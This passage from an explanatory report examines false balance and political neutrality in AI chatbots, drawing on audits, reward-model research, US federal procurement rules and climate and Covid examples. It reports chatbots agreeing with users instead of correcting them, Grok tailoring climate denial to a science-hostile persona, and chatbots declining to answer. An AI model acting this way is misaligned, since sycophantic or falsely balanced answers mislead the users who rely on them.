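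The researchers then showed such responses to 300 people, who rated each statement's accuracy before and after reading. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved beliefs in the right direction. Even then, English speakers labelled the false statements inaccurate in just 46.7% of ratings, compared with 28.7% after indirect pushback. Among Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback significantly changed beliefs. The effects may have been weak partly because the models' responses to these requests averaged about 47 lines, of which two or three contained the correction.

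The false statements in this study were mostly ordinary exam material, on subjects such as anatomy and astronomy. Political neutrality can hardly explain why a model would not firmly correct them. Politeness or a habit of agreeing with users seems more likely, and could also produce some of the hedging that critics attribute to neutrality training.

### Audits that count false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests chatbots with false claims from the news. It measures how often they repeat or fail to debunk those claims, not how often they present settled questions as open. In August 2025, NewsGuard found that chatbots responded to every prompt and gave false information 35% of the time. A year earlier the failure rate had been 49%, but that figure included refusals. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated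 false claims more than 28% of the time in January. An August audit by Lin and Blachez (2026), *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, focused on false claims favourable to China. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk them 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap was mainly due to the Chinese chatbots often declining to respond.

NewsGuard counts a failure when a chatbot repeats the claim or refuses to answer. It has no separate category for replies that list both sides, so its figures don't give a rate of false balance. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) describes three styles of prompt in the test: neutral questions, leading questions that assume the claim is true, and malicious requests designed to get around safeguards. The combined rate therefore overstates or understates, by an unknown amount, how often an ordinary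 person asking a neutral question would see a failure.

### Health questions and the opposite error

An audit in BMJ Open came closer to measuring false balance in commercial chatbots. Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek ten questions in each of five areas prone to misinformation (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). Two experts rated the 250 answers. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that they paid particular attention to whether a chatbot presented a false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. They judged 49.6% of answers problematic, meaning that an answer could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or harm. But the ratings also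 covered accuracy and completeness, so an answer could be problematic without being two-sided, and the share that was falsely balanced could be anywhere below half.

CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Vaccines are the most politically charged of the five areas, so if training for neutrality were the main source of bad answers, the vaccine answers would probably be the worst. This is only weak evidence against the critics, because the topics also differ in how much reliable material a model can learn from, and the researchers ran the audit in February 2025 on models that are now old.

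The audit also found that chatbots often made the opposite mistake, answering confidently and leaving out important caveats, according to HealthDay's *AI health advice could do more harm than good study warns*. Suppose a small trial finds that a supplement slightly improved the sprint times of trained cyclists. An assistant that tells a beginner "this supplement improves performance" leaves out who was studied, how small the effect was and how limited the evidence is. The answer needs a weight-of-evidence statement, as a falsely balanced one does, but it doesn't need an opposing view.

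Researchers who studied AI summaries of scientific articles warn in Stuff (2025) that this kind of over-generalisation could distort scientific understanding on a large scale, especially in medicine. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may contribute, because users often prefer concise and assertive responses. Critics of false balance blame the same kind of training for too much hedging. Both could be right if people reward confidence on subjects where they have no stake and caution where a plain answer might offend them. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that models often default to the most common interpretation in their training data and so understate real scientific disagreement, for example about newly emerging drugs. It provides no test data to support this argument.

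An instruction to hedge less would improve some answers and damage others. A test with only settled questions would reward a model for sounding certain about everything, and a test with only open questions would have the opposite problem. Testers need to include both kinds, label each question as settled or open in advance, and count unwarranted certainty separately from unwarranted doubt.

### Whether neutrality training is the cause

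The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is an anecdote about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler found that a new version promoted fringe climate views in a way earlier versions had not, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*. When a reporter asked about the change, Grok replied that xAI had taken steps to make it "politically neutral", which could amplify minority views such as climate scepticism. That explanation fits the critics' theory, but a chatbot's account of its own training is unreliable, and successive versions differ in many ways besides their treatment of politics.

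Sycophancy may also explain part of Grok's behaviour. Global Witness, a campaign group, posed as users with different outlooks. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* reports that Grok gave climate denial content to the persona who seemed hostile to science. ChatGPT also answered the personas inconsistently.

To test whether neutrality training causes false balance, a developer could train two copies of one model identically, except that only one is rewarded for political neutrality. Researchers would then ask both copies the same neutrally worded questions, some settled, some open and some about values. If the copy rewarded for neutrality gave more space to rejected views on the settled questions, that would support the critics' claim. None of the tests described here makes this comparison, so on this evidence the causal claim is untested. Nor do any of them count how often the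 newest commercial assistants give two-sided answers to neutrally worded questions. Outsiders could run a simpler test without access to training by asking one model the same questions with and without a system prompt that calls for even-handedness. This would isolate the effect of the instruction, but not of the rewards.

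## Who decides what is settled, and the conflict with viewpoint neutrality

Someone has to draw up a list of settled questions for any test of false balance. Few people would argue about the shape of the Earth, but findings that one party's voters accept more readily than the other's are harder to handle. Stating such a finding plainly can make an assistant sound partisan, but softening it misleads users about the evidence.

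### Training for truth and getting a political lean

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues at MIT, 2024) reports signs of this conflict in reward models, which score answers during training so that an assistant learns to produce the kind that scores well. The researchers trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using three sizes of an open model called Pythia and four datasets: science questions, facts about people and things from Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit falsehoods, and obvious facts and falsehoods written by other language models. The 12 resulting reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Eleven of them scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

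Fulay and colleagues considered two explanations for the lean but left the cause open. Political material in the training data could have produced it, but the researchers found such material in only about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and they removed it before training. Style could also be responsible, for example if false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more words like "not". To check this, they trained a very simple model that used only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the facts written by language models, but its results did not clearly match on the other three datasets.

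The results by topic don't fit well with a third explanation, that the left is right about more of the facts. Each number in the table is the paper's overall coefficient for political lean plus its coefficient for that topic. Negative numbers mean the truth-trained models preferred the left-leaning statements.

| Topic | Lean |
|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.232 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.124 |
| Renewable energy | −0.111 |
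| Climate change | −0.066 |
| Taxation | +0.031 |
| Death penalty | +0.151 |

The lean was more than three times as large on labor unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, as on climate change, where one side more often disputes a settled finding. If facts explained the lean, it should be largest on climate change. The models probably learned some association between true-sounding text and political positions that has little to do with evidence. A developer who corrected for the lean on every topic would weaken the climate answers along with the union ones.

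But these were small models, and GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so the results may partly reflect how well it argued each side. A reward model's score is also only indirect evidence of what an assistant tells a user. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left, so training for truth is not the only way to get this result.

### What users perceive as neutral

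In a study described in *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models. They showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 evaluations. Respondents from both parties saw nearly all of the models as leaning towards Democratic views. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies. Democrats perceived one in the models of seven, but thought it was weaker than Republicans did. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's.

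The researchers then prompted models to take a neutral stance. Respondents found the new answers less biased and of higher quality, and the Polarization Research Lab reports that perceived slant fell most among Republicans. On the death penalty, for example, a Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided, which is a good way to answer a question about values.

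Harrison also reports that the neutral answers tended to contain the words "balance", "complex", "sides" and "careful consideration". In an answer about whether vaccines cause autism, the same words would create false balance. The study doesn't show how people would react to such an answer, because its questions were about contentious topics with no clear right answer. Hall and the other researchers planned to test questions with clear facts next, and Hall thought that users might perceive a just-the-facts tone as biased. If so, a company that tuned its assistant to seem neutral would make it less accurate.

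In a later essay, *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall gives an example of misplaced neutrality. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer. Hall argues that developers need models that can distinguish questions where neutrality is appropriate from those where the evidence is strong enough to take a stance.

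### The US government's two demands

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), makes truth and neutrality conditions for selling language models to the US government. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise scientific inquiry and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Its "ideological neutrality" principle requires them to be nonpartisan and not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

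The two principles often agree. Trump's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, which was both inaccurate and, in his view, ideological. The first principle also does not permit false balance, since it calls for uncertainty only where reliable information is lacking or conflicting.

The order's two principles can conflict when a factual question touches on a subject the order treats as ideological. Suppose a federal employee asks whether employers discriminate by race. Researchers have studied this by sending matching job applications under different names, and a truthful answer would report their results. But the order's definition of DEI includes "systemic racism" as a concept that models should not incorporate, so an official might object to the answer. The same definition includes suppressing factual information about race, so another official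 might object if the model left the results out. The order doesn't rank the two principles. It lets vendors meet the neutrality requirement partly through disclosure, for example by publishing a model's system prompt, which gives an honest company some protection.

Budget director Russell Vought turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) required new contracts for language models to cover both principles and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures. Agencies that want more information can ask vendors for the results of bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts, and for scores on ambiguous versus straightforward questions. Those scores could expose false balance, while the paired prompts could reward it, as Anthropic's could. The guidance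 expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has since moved away from the neutrality requirement. Its first draft of a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), repeated both principles almost word for word. Companies objected that "unbiased AI principles" was vague, and a contractors' coalition argued that firms reselling other companies' models generally cannot guarantee neutrality (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause keeps the accuracy requirement but requires only "reasonable efforts", and it drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on October 19, 2026, and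 formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley (2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

But neutrality remains a federal requirement under the order and Vought's guidance. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on October 20 the Pentagon's contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, told acquisition leaders that compliance was mandatory and gave them template contract language. Even under the GSA clause, the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Suppose an official asks for the arguments that natural cycles explain recent warming, and the model adds that climate scientists reject them. Someone who considers climate science partisan could count that unrequested sentence against the model, even though the answer would be misleading without it.

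From 1949 to 1987, the US Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Hall cites critics who said many stations responded by avoiding such issues. AI companies could similarly have their models say less about any fact that might lose them a contract.

### The complaint that balance gives discredited claims credibility

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". The LGBTQ rights organisation GLAAD soon complained that Llama 4 was bringing up conversion therapy, the discredited practice of trying to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (Axios, 2025) quotes GLAAD's argument that treating junk science as equal to established research "legitimizes harmful falsehoods". GLAAD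 also noted that all major medical, psychiatric and psychological organisations had condemned conversion therapy.

The complaint is strongest where a user has to act on the answer. Suppose a parent asks how to help a teenager who has just come out as gay, and the assistant lists conversion therapy as an option, noting that it is controversial. The parent can reasonably assume that some competent professionals recommend it. Terzian's argument about the BBC listener applies here too, except that the answer is private, so no opponent or editor will see it. If the parent acts on it, the harm falls on the teenager, who didn't ask the question. A company that answers millions of such questions can't excuse itself by saying that each sentence was technically true.

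The complaint is weak evidence about Llama 4, though. GLAAD told Axios that it had seen the references in some queries, which doesn't show how common they were. GLAAD's Jenni Olson told Tech Policy Press' *GLAAD Maps Where AI Fails LGBTQ People and How to Fix It* that Meta's announcement had looked like a red flag and prompted the research, but Meta's policy may not have caused the bad answers. Llama 4 Maverick also had the lowest even-handedness score of the six models that Anthropic compared, so Meta's stated aim is a poor guide to how its model behaved.

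### The complaint that "settled" can close a live dispute

The opposite complaint is that companies and official bodies have too much power over what counts as settled. Expert agreement is good evidence when experts reach it independently and can dissent without penalty. If a company or an official body declares a question settled too early, researchers have less reason to look for contrary evidence, and the lack of such evidence then looks like further agreement. AI assistants could make this worse, because a few companies would give the same answer to hundreds of millions of people. Hall wants models to state overwhelming evidence plainly, but also warns against an "expert"-driven monoculture in deciding what counts as truth.

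The early debate over the origin of Covid-19 shows that an open question can be treated as settled. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning as conspiracy theories any suggestion that the virus did not have a natural origin. One organiser was Peter Daszak, whose organisation had passed US research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion. The statement declared no competing interests, and *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure only in June 2021. Facebook announced in February 2021 that it would remove claims that the virus was man-made. Eighteen scientists wrote in *Science* that May that both a natural spillover and a laboratory accident remained viable, and Facebook reversed its policy later that month.

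Those who declared the question settled in 2020 may still have been right about the origin of COVID-19. In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 experts gave a natural origin an average probability of 77% and a research accident 21%. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group said the available evidence leaned towards an animal source, but the group could not rule out a laboratory leak. The error in 2020 was to claim certainty. An answer that gave the two explanations equal weight would also have been wrong, at least by the experts' later estimates.

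A careful definition of "settled" would probably have prevented the mistake, if people had applied it. In February 2020 nobody had found an infected animal source or investigated the laboratory, and 27 signatures did not show what the field as a whole thought. By contrast, the conclusion that humans are causing global warming rests on decades of measurements by competing groups using different methods. Still, an assistant built in 2020 would have found confident statements in a leading journal and very little published dissent, so it could easily have treated the journal's prestige as evidence.

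### Separating facts from values, with climate as the test

One proposed remedy for both complaints is for an assistant to split a question into its factual and value parts, say how strong the evidence is for each factual part, and present competing positions only where the evidence is unsettled or people's values differ. Climate change is a good test because it includes settled factual questions, open factual questions, and questions of value.

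It is settled that humans are causing global warming. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that humans had warmed the planet by 1.07°C since the late nineteenth century, about the same as the 1.06°C observed. A good answer states that humans are the cause without presenting an opposing view. If it mentions that some people disagree, it should add that very few climate scientists do.

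How much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause is a question with a range for an answer. The panel's best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, where "likely" means at least a two-in-three chance. Warming from carbon dioxide depends roughly on the number of doublings:

eventual warming = S × log₂(C / C₀)

Here S is the warming per doubling, C₀ the original concentration and C the new one. Going from 280 to 420 parts per million is 0.585 of a doubling, so it would eventually produce about 1.5°C of warming at the low end of the range and 2.3°C at the high end. An assistant that gave only the best estimate would sound too certain. But the panel is virtually certain that S exceeds 1.5°C, so giving a sceptic's estimate of 1°C equal space would be false balance, even though the exact value of S is unknown.

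Whether to tax carbon depends partly on values. Economists agree that a tax is efficient, but they can't determine how much people today should sacrifice for people in the future. Analysts make part of that choice when they set the discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce the value of future costs for each year of delay. At 1% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $370 today. At 3% it counts as about $52, which supports a much lower tax.

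The discount rate also shows a weakness of the remedy. Some economists set it from the returns that people actually demand on investments, which makes it look like a fact. Others say it expresses how much future generations matter, which is a moral judgment. An assistant that classifies the rate as either a fact or a value therefore takes a side in this dispute. It would do better to explain the disagreement and show how the recommended tax changes with the rate.

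Weight-of-evidence statements are a weaker remedy still when experts disagree about who the relevant experts are. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that Covid-19 was not airborne, a view common among infection-control doctors. That July, 239 scientists, including many specialists in airborne particles, signed an appeal to recognise airborne spread, and the organisation later did so. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of the doctors and 90% of the particle specialists had thought the virus was airborne. A panel of 80 doctors and 20 specialists would have reported 26% agreement, and a panel of 20 doctors and 80 specialists 74%. Both figures would accurately describe the views of their panels. An assistant should say which experts it is counting, and explain the split if another relevant field disagrees.

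The label "settled" can also be wrong even when everyone agrees on who the experts are, so Hall suggests that companies document when their models default to neutrality, when they assert a conclusion and how they handle uncertainty. Outside organisations would check that the documentation is clear, without ruling on which conclusions are correct. The company would still make the first decision, but critics would have something specific to dispute. If a company in 2020 had listed the natural origin of Covid-19 as settled because of the *Lancet* statement, a reader could have pointed out that the statement contained no investigation of the laboratory.
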